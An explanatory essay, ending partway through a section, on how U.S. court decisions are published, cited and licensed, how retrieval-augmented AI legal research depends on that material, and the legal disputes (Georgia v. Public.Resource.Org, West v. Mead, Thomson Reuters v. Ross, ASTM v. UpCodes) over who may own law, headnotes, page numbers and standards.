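# What AI can truthfully claim about the law when the authoritative sources are privately controlled

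## How court decisions are published, cited and searched

Legal research means finding the statutes, regulations and past court decisions that settle a legal question. In the United States these texts are public, but private companies have long sold the page numbers that lawyers use to cite decisions, the summaries that help lawyers find them, and the services that report whether a decision still stands. AI systems answer legal questions largely by searching collections of the same material, and a system can search only what someone has given it access to. The claims it can truthfully make about the law therefore depend on how and in what form decisions reach the public.

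### Precedent and primary sources

American courts follow precedent. When a court decides a case, it states the legal rule behind the result, and the courts below it must apply that rule in later, similar cases. The federal courts have three levels: district courts, which hold trials; thirteen courts of appeals, most of which cover a region known as a circuit; and the Supreme Court. A precedential ruling of the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit binds the federal district courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the Virgin Islands, as well as later three-judge panels of the Third Circuit. Courts elsewhere may find the ruling persuasive but are free to reject it.

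The Congressional Research Service explains in *The U.S. Courts of Appeals* (2026) that the courts of appeals frequently have the last word in their own territory because the Supreme Court issues few precedential decisions a year. The Service lists 97 conflicts between circuits that arose or deepened in 2025. Because of such conflicts, a statement about federal law may be true in Philadelphia but false in New York.

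A court may follow a ruling because it is bound to or because it finds the reasoning persuasive, and *ASTM v. UpCodes*, a 2026 dispute over whether a startup may post copyrighted building standards that cities have made into law, involved both kinds of force. In *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc*, Judge Restrepo (2026) adopted the reasoning of a 2023 D.C. Circuit ruling that did not bind the Third Circuit but that the panel found persuasive. *UpCodes* was itself binding two months later, when the Third Circuit heard *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, in which the owner of the legal database Westlaw accused a startup, Ross Intelligence, of copying its editorial work. In the transcript from the Third Circuit (2026), Ross's lawyer opens by arguing that *UpCodes* obliged the judges to reverse the ruling against Ross. Thomson Reuters had argued the opposite, and LawSites, in *Each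 Side Claims the Same Recent Ruling Supports Its Position* (2026), remarked on how differently the two sides read the opinion. The panel, which also included Restrepo, ruled for Thomson Reuters in September. A lawyer or an AI system can therefore have the full text of a binding decision and still be wrong about how far its rule extends.

Statutes, regulations and court decisions are primary sources because they are themselves law. Treatises, news reports and summaries are commentary and bind nobody, however good they are. Restrepo cites a well-known treatise, *Nimmer on Copyright*, to support one point, but the rule itself comes from the court. Thomson Reuters' *Appellee's Briefing Regarding American Society for Testing and Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) describes Westlaw's own summaries as "not law" and says an editor at the rival service Lexis might analyse the same case differently.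 Whether a text is law does not depend on who wrote it. The U.S. Copyright Office's summary, *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026), is commentary even though the Office is a public body. A private society's steel standard can be law if a city's building code incorporates it by reference.

### Private reporters and the Key Number System

The young United States had few official reporters, the printed series in which courts' decisions appear. Commercial publishers filled the gap, including West Publishing, now part of Thomson Reuters, as Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) recounts in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. West started the Federal Reporter in 1880 and had regional series covering every state by the end of the 1880s, so lawyers could follow the whole country's case law in one format from one publisher. Several states later gave up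 their own official reporters and relied on West's. Lawyers and judges ordinarily cite the Federal Reporter, now in its fourth series (F.4th), for decisions of the federal courts of appeals.

Thomson Reuters's brief says that *Callaghan v. Myers*, an 1888 Supreme Court decision that headnotes can be copyrighted, led to the development of the reporter system. West's federal series was already eight years old by then, so the ruling may have protected West's investment but did not prompt it.

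Before computers, a lawyer with a question about fair use could not search the text of a hundred thousand printed opinions. West addressed this with the Key Number System, an outline of American law that gives each point a topic and a number. Editors read each new opinion, write headnotes that briefly state its points of law, and file each headnote under the matching number. A lawyer who has found one useful case can then look up the number on a relevant headnote to find headnotes on the same point from other courts, even if those courts used different words.

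Montgomery-Reeves writes that the editors are told to keep a headnote to 800 characters where possible and generally follow the court's language, but to make each headnote understandable to a reader who does not have the opinion. On Westlaw, the headnotes appear above the decision, and clicking one takes the reader to the passage it is based on. Thomson Reuters has also used the headnotes, a finding tool from the print era, to train its own AI search function, WestSearch Plus.

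### From docket entry to reporter page

*ASTM v. UpCodes* took several forms in about five weeks, the first being an entry on a docket, the running list of filings and orders that a court keeps for each case. The appeal was No. 24-2965 in the Third Circuit, and the trial-court case was No. 2:24-cv-01895 in Philadelphia. Federal dockets are on PACER (Public Access to Court Electronic Records), the judiciary's online system, which charges for most documents but not for opinions. Commercial and free services copy parts of it. Law360's docket page for the trial-court case, *American Society for Testing and Materials v. UpCodes, Inc. et al* (2024), refers readers to PACER for additional or older documents.

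A docket entry shows that a decision exists and when the court filed it, but not what the court decided in enough detail for a lawyer to use. Legal Tech Monitor's *Third Circuit Opinion in No. 25-3032* (2026) was written from the court, docket number and filing date of a new opinion, without its text, and says that any assessment of the holding would have to wait for the opinion itself.

On 7 April 2026 the Third Circuit posted its opinion in *UpCodes* as a free 35-page PDF containing all of the court's reasoning. The PDF has no headnotes, and it has no reporter citation because no volume yet contained the decision. A court may also amend an opinion after posting it. Cozen O'Connor's *Notice of Appeal* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, mentions two other precedential Third Circuit cases in which the panels later issued amended opinions. The changes were minor and didn't affect the outcomes,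 but a quotation from the first version might no longer match the amended one.

Free copies of the same decision also differ in small ways. The court's PDF of *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc.* gives the wrong volume number, 593 instead of 598, in a citation to the Supreme Court's *Warhol* decision. The copy on FindLaw, a free legal website, has the correct volume and adds parallel citations to other publishers' Supreme Court reporters. But it lacks two ellipses that mark omitted words in quotations, and it has no star pagination, which marks where each page of the Federal Reporter begins.

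Lawyers needed to cite the *UpCodes* decision before it appeared in a printed reporter. Nine days after the decision, Cendali (2026) wrote to the Third Circuit for Thomson Reuters, in *Response to ROSS's Fed. R. App. P.28(j) Letter*, and cited it by docket number, with "Op." as shorthand for the opinion. On 27 April the court ordered both sides in the Ross case to explain what *UpCodes* meant for their appeal. That order, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH, et al v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), cites the decision as 2026 WL 935309. "WL" stands for Westlaw, and the number is the one Westlaw gave the document in its database. The court was citing its own three-week-old precedent by a number from a private database owned by Thomson Reuters, a party to the case.

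Lexis assigns its own numbers to decisions. Authors Alliance (2025), a nonprofit for writers, cited a California trial-court ruling, *Kadrey v. Meta*, as 2025 U.S. Dist. LEXIS 121064. Readers can't use one company's number to find the other's copy, and those without a subscription can't use either number to find a copy, so they have to rely on the court, the docket number and the date. For some decisions, a database number is the only citation available for a time. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Document* (2026), a free archive's entry for an Eighth Circuit opinion of January 2026, has a docket number and a Westlaw number but no reporter page. Law firms sometimes leave the volume and page blank. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Publishing Technical Standards Incorporated by Reference in the Law* does this for the D.C. Circuit's 2023 ruling, then gives the Westlaw number.

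By 11 May, 34 days after the decision, Thomson Reuters' lawyers were citing *UpCodes* as 172 F.4th 253 (volume 172 of the Federal Reporter's fourth series, starting at page 253). They could also cite the exact page for each point, between 261 and 271. Most later courts will cite the case in this form. *Free Law Project Is Scanning America's Case Law* (Palin, 2026) describes the delay for a free publisher. The nonprofit Free Law Project runs about 200 programs that collect new decisions from court websites almost immediately for its open collection, CourtListener. The official page numbers come much later, except in the roughly 20 states whose courts assign neutral citations.

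### The four layers of a published decision

What lawyers call "the case" has four parts that come from different sources: the text of the decision, its citation, the editorial summary and the record of how later courts have treated it.

| Layer | In *ASTM v. UpCodes* | Who produces it | What is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The opinion of 7 April 2026 | The court | All of it, from the court and sites such as FindLaw |
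| Citation | 172 F.4th 253; 2026 WL 935309 | Thomson Reuters | The numbers, once others quote them; the page breaks inside the opinion are harder to get |
| Editorial summary | Headnotes with key numbers | Thomson Reuters; other publishers write their own | Rival summaries, such as that of the U.S. Copyright Office |
| Later treatment | Later decisions that follow, limit or reject it | Later courts; citator companies gather and classify it | The later opinions, one by one |

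Nobody owns the text of court opinions, and Thomson Reuters disclaims any copyright in the federal opinions on Westlaw. Anyone may read an opinion and describe it, so summaries are open to competition. For example, the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UPCODES Inc* (2026) is a free summary of that case. The free summaries lack West's scale and its single nationwide numbering system.

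Unlike the other layers, the record of later treatment cannot be contained in any copy of the decision. A PDF from April 2026 cannot show what a court did in September. That information is in other documents, often mentioned in passing. On page 9 of *UpCodes*, for instance, Restrepo cites a 2003 Third Circuit case, *Video Pipeline*, and adds that a 2019 case abrogated it on other grounds, so it remains usable for his point but not for some other one. Someone who reads only *Video Pipeline* will not learn this. Services called citators exist to collect such remarks and attach a warning to the older case, and the leading ones belong to Westlaw and Lexis.

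### Unpublished decisions and trial-court orders

Federal courts of appeals resolve most of their cases in decisions they label unpublished or non-precedential. "Unpublished" is misleading, because the courts do release the texts. These decisions do not bind later panels and do not normally appear in the Federal Reporter, but lawyers may still cite them as persuasive authority. The Second Circuit calls them "summary orders". Its order in *Frank Mora v. New York State Unified Court System* (2026) includes a notice that anyone who cites a summary order must give a copy to any party without a lawyer, presumably because the court expects that such a party may have trouble finding it.

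Trial court decisions do not bind other judges, even in the same courthouse. Some still appear in a reporter, but many orders never do. The Authors Alliance brief cites *Kadrey* only by its docket and Lexis numbers, while *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026), filed by a digital-rights group and a technology-industry coalition, cites it as 788 F. Supp. 3d 1026. F. Supp. 3d is West's series for federal trial courts.

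In a footnote in *UpCodes*, Restrepo traces the D.C. litigation over posted standards through four rulings, which have different types of citation. A trial judge ruled for the standards bodies in 2017, the D.C. Circuit reversed in 2018 and asked for a fuller record, the trial court found fair use in 2022, and the D.C. Circuit affirmed in 2023. The last three rulings have reporter citations. The 2017 ruling has only a docket number and a Westlaw number, 2017 WL 473822. Anyone studying how the law on this question changed needs the 2017 ruling, but it is the hardest of the four to look up without a subscription.

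### How retrieval-augmented generation works

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers using documents found by a search, not just what it learned in training. Suppose a builder asks how thin the wall of a steel pipe pile may be in Philadelphia. Restrepo traces the answer through several texts. The Philadelphia Building Code adopts the 2018 International Building Code. Section 1810.3.2.3 of that code requires steel pipe piles to meet the material requirements of A252, a standard of the American Society for Testing and Materials (ASTM). Under A252, the wall may be at most 12.5 percent thinner than its nominal thickness, so a nominal half-inch wall must measure at least 0.4375 inch. A table in the standard's appendix lists the minimums for various thicknesses.

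The operator of the system has to assemble a collection before anyone can ask this, and the first errors arise at that stage. A document may be missing, as when a feed supplies docket data without the opinion. It may also be locked, which is harder to notice because a request for a locked page usually returns something. Mealey's *3rd Circuit* (2026), a subscription news report on *UpCodes*, shows one long sentence and an ellipsis to a visitor who has not paid, and software may wrongly record that teaser as the full report. A252 is locked in that ASTM sells it, although UpCodes shows it free to anyone with an account. A collection can also have the wrong edition. ASTM has updated nine of the ten standards in the lawsuit since the 2018 code adopted them, so for those nine the edition now on sale is not the one that became law in Philadelphia.

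Next the software splits each document into passages, commonly a few hundred words long, because search works better on short pieces. Splitting causes more problems for legal writing than for most other writing. Opinions are full of citations like "*Id.* at 1268", which means "the case just cited, page 1268", and a passage that starts after the case's name no longer shows which case is meant. Splitting can also separate a conclusion from its qualifications. Restrepo concludes that UpCodes reasonably copied whole standards, then adds in a footnote that this does not cover every standard the building code merely mentions. The footnote starts on the same page as the conclusion in the court's PDF, but FindLaw's copy puts all the notes at the end, so a splitter will almost certainly separate the two.

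The software then builds an index. One type of index records which words occur in which passages. Another uses a model to turn each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. When a user asks a question, the system turns it into a vector *q* and compares *q* with each passage's vector *d*, often by the cosine of the angle between them, (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|). It keeps the highest-scoring passages, perhaps twenty.

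Such a search nearly always returns something. If A252 is not in the collection, the twenty best passages will be about other piles, other standards or other cities' codes, in the same format as a correct result. Coverage is the share of relevant documents that the collection contains, and recall is the share of those that the search finds. Multiplying the two gives the share that reaches the model. With coverage of 80 percent and recall of 90 percent, 72 percent of the relevant documents reach the model. A perfect search would raise that only to 80 percent. Many current systems search repeatedly and open whole documents before they answer, which improves recall but doesn't help with documents outside the collection.

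A second model often re-ranks the results. Ross's product, which searched about ten million opinions and returned passages without writing anything new, shows how a system learns what to put first. Its contractor wrote some 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, labelled "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant". Labels like these teach a system which passages are relevant, but not how much legal authority they carry. The D.C. Circuit's 2023 ruling and *UpCodes* use much the same language about much the same facts, but only *UpCodes* binds a federal judge in Philadelphia. The 2017 ruling for the standards bodies is also highly relevant to a question about posting standards. If the collection has that ruling but not the 2018 reversal, the system can quote the ruling accurately and still be wrong when it reports that posting the standards infringes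 copyright.

The language model receives the question together with the top passages and writes an answer. Where the passages don't cover the question, it may rely on what it learned in training without marking the change. An accurate answer to the builder would cite the section of the International Building Code and name A252 as the standard that the system could not open. A less careful answer would supply a percentage. That percentage could be right, since Restrepo quotes it in his opinion and a search of case law alone might find it, but the source would then be a judge's description of the standard rather than the standard itself.

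Last, the system attaches citations, usually by linking each sentence to a passage it retrieved. The link can lead to a real document that does not support the sentence. Page numbers can also differ between versions of an opinion. The remark that UpCodes publishes "only what the law is" is on page 14 of the court's PDF, but Thomson Reuters cites it to pages 263–265 of the reporter (F.4th). A system that has only the PDF can truthfully cite page 14 of that PDF. If the system gives an F.4th page instead, it took the number from someone else's citation or made it up.

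## The case for treating law and its citations as public property

Open-law groups argue that people must be able to read, copy and cite the law that binds them without paying a private owner or asking its permission. The argument rests on the courts' presumption that everyone knows the law. In *Nash v. Lathrop*, an 1886 case on the publication of court decisions, the highest court of Massachusetts reasoned that because "every citizen is presumed to know the law", everyone should have free access to it.

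Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit that puts government records and legal texts online, posted Georgia's official annotated code without permission, refused the state's demands to stop, and defended itself in court, where it asked for the whole code to be declared public property. Free Law Project is more concerned with court records. Its newsletter *Paywalls on court documents impede democracy* (2026) describes PACER as a barrier between the public and the courts it is supposed to oversee. *Why Law Dork's Chris Geidner Supports Free Law Project* (Geidner, 2026) extends the complaint to citations, because the ones lawyers use for most decisions come from for-profit publishers.

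The Association of Research Libraries' *Libraries Oppose the Protecting and Enhancing Public Access to Codes* (2026), a letter from a group of 123 libraries opposing the Pro Codes Act, objects to websites that show legally binding standards in read-only form and make visitors accept terms of service. Such terms can forbid downloading, annotating, translating or text-mining the law. Indexing documents for retrieval is a form of text-mining, so the terms can bar an AI system from indexing a standard that anyone may read in a browser.

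Courts have accepted parts of the claim that law and its citations are public property. The Supreme Court ruled in 1834 that nobody could own its opinions, but in 1986 a federal appeals court stopped a rival of the legal publisher West from showing West's page numbers.

### Officials cannot own the law they write

The rule about opinions is part of the government edicts doctrine, under which judges and legislators cannot hold copyright in what they write as part of their official duties. In *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org, Inc.* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court traced the doctrine to three nineteenth-century cases.

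In *Wheaton v. Peters* (1834), Wheaton, the Supreme Court's third Reporter of Decisions, sued Peters, the fourth. Reporters compiled the Court's opinions into volumes. Wheaton argued that the opinions were new and original, that they "must have belonged to some one", and that the Justices had tacitly given them to him. The Court unanimously concluded, giving almost no reasons, that no reporter could have a copyright in its opinions and that the judges could not confer one.

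In *Banks v. Manchester* (1888), the authorised publisher of the Ohio Supreme Court's decisions sued a competitor for copying opinions and the summaries that the judges had written. The US Supreme Court held that a judge doing a judge's work is not an "author" under the copyright statute, so the publisher had no copyright to acquire. *Callaghan v. Myers*, decided in the same term, limited this rule by holding that an Illinois court reporter could own the headnotes he had written, because he had no power to make law. Headnotes written by a publisher are therefore not free to copy, unlike those written by a judge.

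Georgia's code fell between these cases. Under each statute, the *Official Code of Georgia Annotated* prints annotations, which summarise court decisions and attorney general's opinions on that statute and list related articles. Researchers at Lexis drafted them to detailed specifications from the Code Revision Commission, a state body with nine legislators among its fifteen members. The contract made the annotations works for hire, so copyright law treated the Commission as their author. Lexis got the exclusive right to sell the code, and in return it limited the price and put the statutes online free, without the annotations. When Public.Resource.Org posted the complete code, the Commission sued over the annotations alone. It won in the trial court, which reasoned that the annotations lacked the force of law, but lost in the Eleventh Circuit.

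The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Georgia by five votes to four. Chief Justice Roberts asked whether the author was a judge or legislator and, if so, whether the work was part of the author's official duties. He treated the Commission as an arm of the legislature, which funded and staffed it and approved the annotations each year before merging them with the statutes. He rejected Georgia's argument that the annotations could be copyrighted because they lack the force of law. *Banks* had already denied copyright to judges' headnotes, which also lack that force, and the same rule covers dissenting opinions. Roberts added that Georgia's test would let states charge the public for committee reports and other legislative history.

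Justice Thomas, dissenting, thought the old cases behind the doctrine might rest on the people's sovereignty over their own law, on judges not needing copyright as a reason to write, or on fair notice of binding rules. He argued that none of these reasons covers annotations, because annotations are not law, their publishers do respond to the prospect of profit, and readers get notice from the statutes and decisions themselves. He also doubted that courts could apply the majority's rule consistently, since Roberts had not explained how many legislators a commission must include to count as an arm of the legislature. Another 25 jurisdictions relied on arrangements like Georgia's.

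Justice Ginsburg's dissent was narrower. She agreed that nobody can own what legislators write while making law, but she did not think annotating was making law. Annotators start after the legislature has passed a statute, describe what others have said about it, and write for the public.

Roberts's rule is simple to apply to judges but, as Thomas says, harder to apply to commissions. It also covers less than the phrase "no one can own the law" suggests. West sells its own annotated Georgia code, and Thomas points to a section where the official edition and West's both annotate the same 2014 decision. Anyone may now copy the official note, but West's remains private because no lawmaker wrote it. The doctrine also doesn't require anyone to provide a copy of a text that nobody owns.

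### Page numbers as a means of control

West could not own the opinions, but everyone cited them by the page numbers in its printed volumes. *The Creative as Enemy of the True* (Tussey, 1999) explains that these page numbers had little commercial value until electronic research arrived. After that, an online publisher had to show where West's pages began and ended, or its customers could not properly cite the opinions it sold.

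Mead Data Central, which then owned the LEXIS service, had always displayed the volume and first page of West's report with each case. West accepted this as fair use, the defence that permits some copying without a licence. In June 1985 Mead announced that it would add star pagination, which would also mark where each later page of West's report began. West sued and obtained a preliminary injunction, which the Eighth Circuit upheld in 1986 in *West Publishing Co. v. Mead Data Central, Inc.*

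The majority held that West probably had a copyright in its arrangement of cases, because sorting opinions by court, region and subject and then ordering them within volumes took "labor, talent, and judgment". It did not hold that West owned the page numbers, but it reasoned that star pagination would disclose the arrangement. A LEXIS user could read to the last page of one case, note the page number, call up the case that began on the next page, and go through a whole volume this way. Mead objected that nobody would pay for so many searches, but the judges replied that a copy can infringe even if it is expensive. They added that star pagination would infringe even if users could not page through a volume, because it showed exactly where in West's arrangement each passage lay.

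Tussey identifies a gap in this reasoning. The court did not address the fact that users could already reconstruct the order of the cases from the first-page citations, which West allowed. Oliver's partial dissent in *West Publishing Company v. Mead Data Central, Inc* quotes the terms of the injunction, which covered the page numbers of every West reporter published since 2 January 1910. The companies settled in 1988, before the trial produced a verdict. Lexis began paying West for a license, and West licensed almost nobody else.

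Mead had also argued that page numbers are facts, which nobody can own. The Eighth Circuit answered that each listing in a telephone directory is also a fact, but copying all of them is infringement. The Supreme Court rejected that view in 1991 in *Feist v. Rural Telephone Service*, a case about telephone directories.

*Feist* made originality a constitutional requirement for copyright. As Tussey sets out the test, a work must come from its author and show at least a minimal degree of creativity. Facts do not qualify because people discover them rather than create them. Someone who compiles facts can own a creative selection or arrangement of them, but this "thin" protection stops others only from copying the selection or arrangement almost verbatim, and never covers the facts. *Feist* also ended the "sweat of the brow" theory, under which courts had protected compilers for their labour alone.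 Later courts have tended to find alphabetical, geographical and chronological order unoriginal.

A page break in a law report seems clearly to be an unoriginal fact, since it falls wherever the type fills the page. But the Supreme Court had not mentioned West's volumes in *Feist*, and *Mead* still bound trial judges in the Eighth Circuit. In 1996 one of them, in Minnesota, ruled for West against Oasis, a publisher planning a CD-ROM of Florida cases. The judge thought *Mead* had applied essentially the same standard of creativity as *Feist*.

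### The terms of the Thomson-West merger

Thomson's purchase of West that year, for $3.4 billion according to the Los Angeles Times' *Thomson's Bid for West Publishing Nears Approval*, gave the government a chance to intervene. The Justice Department and seven states sued to stop the merger of the largest and third-largest American publishers of law books, and announced a settlement the same day. Friedman (1996), the judge in the case, reviewed its terms in *United States v. the Thomson Corp*. Under the settlement, the companies would sell about fifty publications and the citator Auto-Cite, and license star pagination to any publisher that asked.

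Under the first version of the settlement, the licence to show where West's pages ended cost 9 cents per thousand characters in the first year, rising to 13 cents. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and State Attorneys General Revise Thomson/West Merger Settlement* (1996) announced a reduction to 4 cents, rising to 9 cents over seven years. Licensees owed the fee separately for each format. A small company with an online collection of 100,000 opinions averaging 20,000 characters each would have paid $80,000 in the first year and $180,000 in the seventh, before inflation.

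Licensees also had to promise not to challenge West's copyright. Thomson dropped that condition after Judge Friedman criticised it at a hearing, but in December 1996 he still refused to approve the settlement. He considered the copyright claim "dubious" after *Feist* and did not want a court order to let West profit from it while other courts were deciding whether it was valid. Small publishers would have to pay for either a licence or a lawsuit, even though they had the better legal argument. He suggested free licences until the courts ruled on the claim.

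The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (1997) requires the merged company to license any third party, but it lists maximum fees of 4 to 9 cents and leaves the detailed terms to a model licence. It also records that the government did not believe anyone needed a licence.

### Matthew Bender, HyperLaw and their discs

Two CD-ROM publishers, Matthew Bender and HyperLaw, had meanwhile asked a New York court to declare that they needed no license from West to add star pagination. Matthew Bender sold New York and federal opinions, with the text licensed from LEXIS. HyperLaw got its opinions directly from the courts, and its disc of federal appeals decisions included many more cases than West printed.

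In November 1998 the Second Circuit ruled against West by two votes to one. *Matthew Bender & Co., Inc. v. West Pub. Co* (Jacobs, 1998) gave two grounds. The first addressed a point that the *Mead* court had passed over. West conceded that rivals could cite the first page of each case, and those citations already revealed its arrangement. Star pagination added only the location of page breaks, which involved no originality on West's part. By then West admitted that a computer program inserted them.

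The second ground was that a disc copies West's arrangement only if the disc itself presents the cases in West's order, and these discs did not. A user could rebuild a West volume by typing a long series of commands, but the user would then be the one arranging the cases. Tussey notes that West could name nobody who had done this except its own lawyers. Judge Sweet dissented, reasoning that pagination was part of an arrangement West could protect and that *Mead* remained good law after *Feist*.

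HyperLaw also wanted to scan opinions from West's books after removing the headnotes and other editorial matter. West claimed copyright in the smaller changes that remained, such as the layout of party names and dates, details about the lawyers, and added citations to other reporters. In a companion opinion issued the same day, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (1998) found these changes too conventional to be original and observed that protecting the citations would give West an effective monopoly over commercial case reports that contained them.

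After these rulings, a rival could buy West's volumes, scan the opinions and publish them with West's page numbers, but it still could not use the headnotes or the Key Number System. It also had to pay for the books and the scanning. Because the rulings did not bind the Eighth Circuit, where West was based, a publisher with customers there still faced some legal risk.

Publishers also used contracts to keep control. LLRX's *Jurisline.com and Matthew Bender* (2000) describes how Matthew Bender, by then allied with the owner of Lexis, sued Jurisline, a website offering court opinions, for fraud and breach of contract rather than copyright infringement. A company that cannot own an opinion can still sell its copy on the condition that the buyer does not republish it. The library associations object to terms of service for the same reason.

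The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement by Assistant Attorney General Joel Klein on Bender v. West Decision* (1998) predicted that the pagination ruling would bring more competition and lower prices in legal publishing. The available evidence suggests that prices rose instead, though it does not isolate the ruling's effect. *Merging West and Thomson* (2005), an econometric study in the *Law Library Journal*, found that the merged company's prices for legal serials rose significantly after the merger, despite the forced sale of more than fifty titles. The merger may have raised prices that the ruling then restrained, or the ruling may have had little effect on serials, many of which are not case reports.

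### What access costs

According to Free Law Project's *A Complete Chronology of PACER Fees and Policies* (2017), the federal courts first billed PACER users by the minute, at a rate of 60 cents from March 1996, then switched to 7 cents a page in 1998. The rate has been 10 cents a page since 2012. PACER's *Temporary Fee Increase Effective Jan. 1, 2027* (2026) announces a rise to 12 cents for five years to help pay for a new case management and public access system.

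Several rules limit the charge, which falls mainly on dockets, briefs, motions and evidence because opinions are free. PACER bills for no more than 30 pages of most documents, so a long brief costs at most $3 at the current rate, although transcripts have no such cap. It also waives the bill of anyone who uses $30 or less in a quarter, and that threshold rises to $40 in January. At 12 cents a page, $40 will cover 333 pages, compared with the 300 that $30 covers at 10 cents. Occasional users will be slightly better off, so the increase will fall on journalists, researchers and companies that download in bulk. A million pages of short filings will cost $120,000 instead of $100,000.

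The Judicial Conference's *Electronic Public Access Fee Schedule* (2012) exempts some users from all fees, including lawyers the courts pay to defend people who cannot afford counsel. Courts can also grant waivers to others, but a waiver may restrict what the recipient does with the documents. Above the Law's *Nonprofit Forced To Delete Thousands Of Court Documents* (2022) reports that Free Law Project had to remove documents from its archive because someone had obtained them under a waiver. This restriction matters more to an open collection than the price does, since a paying user may republish a filing.

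The judiciary says the fees reimburse the cost of electronic access, which is the purpose Congress set. In 2020 the Federal Circuit ruled that the courts had misspent part of the money. Patrice (2020) welcomed the decision in *Appeals Court Confirms What You Already Knew*, remarking that he had found the opinion more easily on the court's homepage than on PACER. While the lawsuit was pending, the judiciary doubled the quarterly waiver to $30, which removed fees for about three-quarters of users. The government later settled for $125 million.

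Critics say the charge is still far above cost. Fix the Court's *Price Gouging Meets Chutzpah* (2026), a statement from a group that campaigns for more open courts, estimates that retrieving a page costs a tiny fraction of a penny. That is plausible for retrieval alone, but it leaves out the cost of building and securing the system, which the judiciary wants the new fee to help cover. The main disagreement is over whether users or taxpayers should pay for the system. A Senate bill introduced in June would make PACER free and, according to Fix the Court (2026), require neutral citations for federal orders and opinions. Techdirt's *The Courts’ Solution To Overpriced Court Records* is sceptical of the bill's chances because similar bills are introduced almost every year and fail.

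Prices for commercial legal research are harder to document. Geidner writes that few people outside a law firm or university can afford it, but gives no figure. According to the opinions in the Georgia case, the official annotated code cost $412 in 2020. Thomas, citing the state, compares its 2016 price of $404 with $2,570 for West's competing edition. These prices for one state's printed codes are little guide to what a law firm pays for Westlaw or Lexis today, but they show the value of the price limit that Georgia negotiated in exchange for exclusive rights. Thomas warned that if states could not offer copyright, they might stop producing annotated codes, and readers would have only the edition that cost six times as much.

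### What a reader can do with the text alone

In the Georgia case, Roberts imagined a citizen reading the "economy-class" version of the code, the free one without annotations. The citizen would find statutes that charge political candidates hefty fees with no exception for the poor, criminalize broad categories of consensual sex, and exempt certain evidence from the usual rules, but would not learn that the Georgia Supreme Court had held important parts of these laws unconstitutional. An AI system that retrieved only the free code would not find those rulings either.

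Thomas replied that the citizen could read the court decisions, which are also public. That is true, but only helps a citizen who knows there is a decision to look for. Full-text search makes his point stronger than it would have been in the age of print, because someone can search a free collection of Georgia opinions for the statute's number and may well find the ruling, if the collection has it. The search won't necessarily show whether the ruling still stands.

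In the 1996 merger case, the Justice Department concluded that Lexis could not compete effectively with Westlaw without Auto-Cite, the citator it licensed from Thomson, even though Lexis had a vast collection of opinions and a licence for West's page numbers. Friedman reports that the government found Auto-Cite valuable mainly because it gave accurate, current citations and showed whether a case was still good law. West's rival product, Insta-Cite, lacked some of the negative history from before 1972. The complaint also treated plain editions of codes and cases as no substitute for editions with headnotes and annotations. These views on citators, headnotes and annotations carry some weight because the department was unsympathetic to West's copyright claim.

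People without lawyers may need more than access to the text of the law. Free Law Project describes a visit by its director of justice initiatives, Jessica Frank, to an eviction court in Columbus, Ohio, where many tenants did not know their options, what would happen next, or when they could raise a problem such as mould that the landlord had not fixed. A free copy of the relevant statute would contain part of the answer, but tenants would still have to find the right section, understand it and connect it to the procedure in that courtroom. The group is now building tools to help them.

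Free access to the text of the law helps people who build legal research tools more than it helps someone reading alone. Anyone writing rival headnotes or compiling a citator needs the opinions. HyperLaw could publish more federal appeals decisions than West because nobody owned them. If one company had owned the opinions, it could have decided who could summarise or index them. This supports the open-law claim to the text and to the page numbers, which rivals need so that their customers can cite what they find. It does not establish that headnotes or citator warnings should also be free, since a competitor with the opinions can write its own if it can pay for the editors.

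## The case for private ownership of headnotes and technical standards

Publishers and standards bodies argue that copyright funds work the public would otherwise lack. A headnote or a building standard costs a lot to write but almost nothing to copy. A rival that copies it has no editors or committees to fund, so it can charge less than the organisation that wrote it. Copyright forbids this copying for a limited time, and sales during that time fund new headnotes or the next revision of the standard.

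Writing headnotes for case law takes a large investment. Ross's lawyer told the Third Circuit that Westlaw holds 28 million headnotes. If an editor spent only fifteen minutes on each, they would have taken seven million hours, or about 3,500 years of full-time work.

LexisNexis, Westlaw's main rival, has headnotes of its own to protect, and it filed a brief supporting Thomson Reuters. Copyright Alliance's *Amicus Briefs in 'Thomson Reuters v. Ross' Case*, a summary by a group that represents copyright owners, reports that LexisNexis warned that publishers would stop writing headnotes if competitors could copy them freely. Courts, small firms, legal aid offices and people without lawyers would then lose a tool they depend on, according to the brief. LexisNexis also described itself and Thomson Reuters as "ardent competitors", and offered this as proof that owning headnotes gives nobody a monopoly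 over the law. The brief is good evidence that a second company can write its own headnotes, but weaker evidence that a third could, since a newcomer would face two companies that have been accumulating editorial work for decades.

Volunteers from industry, government and universities draft most of the text of technical standards on committees, while the standards body pays for staff, meetings, voting and publishing. ASTM covers these costs by selling its standards, singly or by subscription, and by licensing them. Critics argue that the volunteers would write without royalties because their employers need common standards. Standards bodies reply that the money supports the process rather than the writers, and that without sales they would have to raise more from members, which could give the largest manufacturers more say over safety rules.

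Both sides can also cite government adoption of these standards. A city that adopts one avoids the cost of writing its own, and if adoption ended the copyright, a standards body would lose its sales just when its work had succeeded. But adoption also creates customers, because a builder who might have ignored a voluntary standard now has to follow it.

In the Ross appeal, the American National Standards Institute (2025), which coordinates private standard-setting in the United States, joined other standards bodies in supporting Thomson Reuters. They argue in their brief that private authors can own what they write on legal subjects and that the government edicts doctrine does not apply to them. Legal publishers and standards bodies share an interest here, although standards often become law and headnotes never do. In 2026 the Third Circuit ruled for the owner of the headnotes and against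 the owner of the standards.

### How Ross trained its search engine

Ross began with three computer science students at the University of Toronto who entered an IBM competition. They wanted lawyers to be able to ask a question in plain language instead of building a keyword search. Their company had about ten million court opinions, but it also needed worked examples to teach a computer which passage answers which question.

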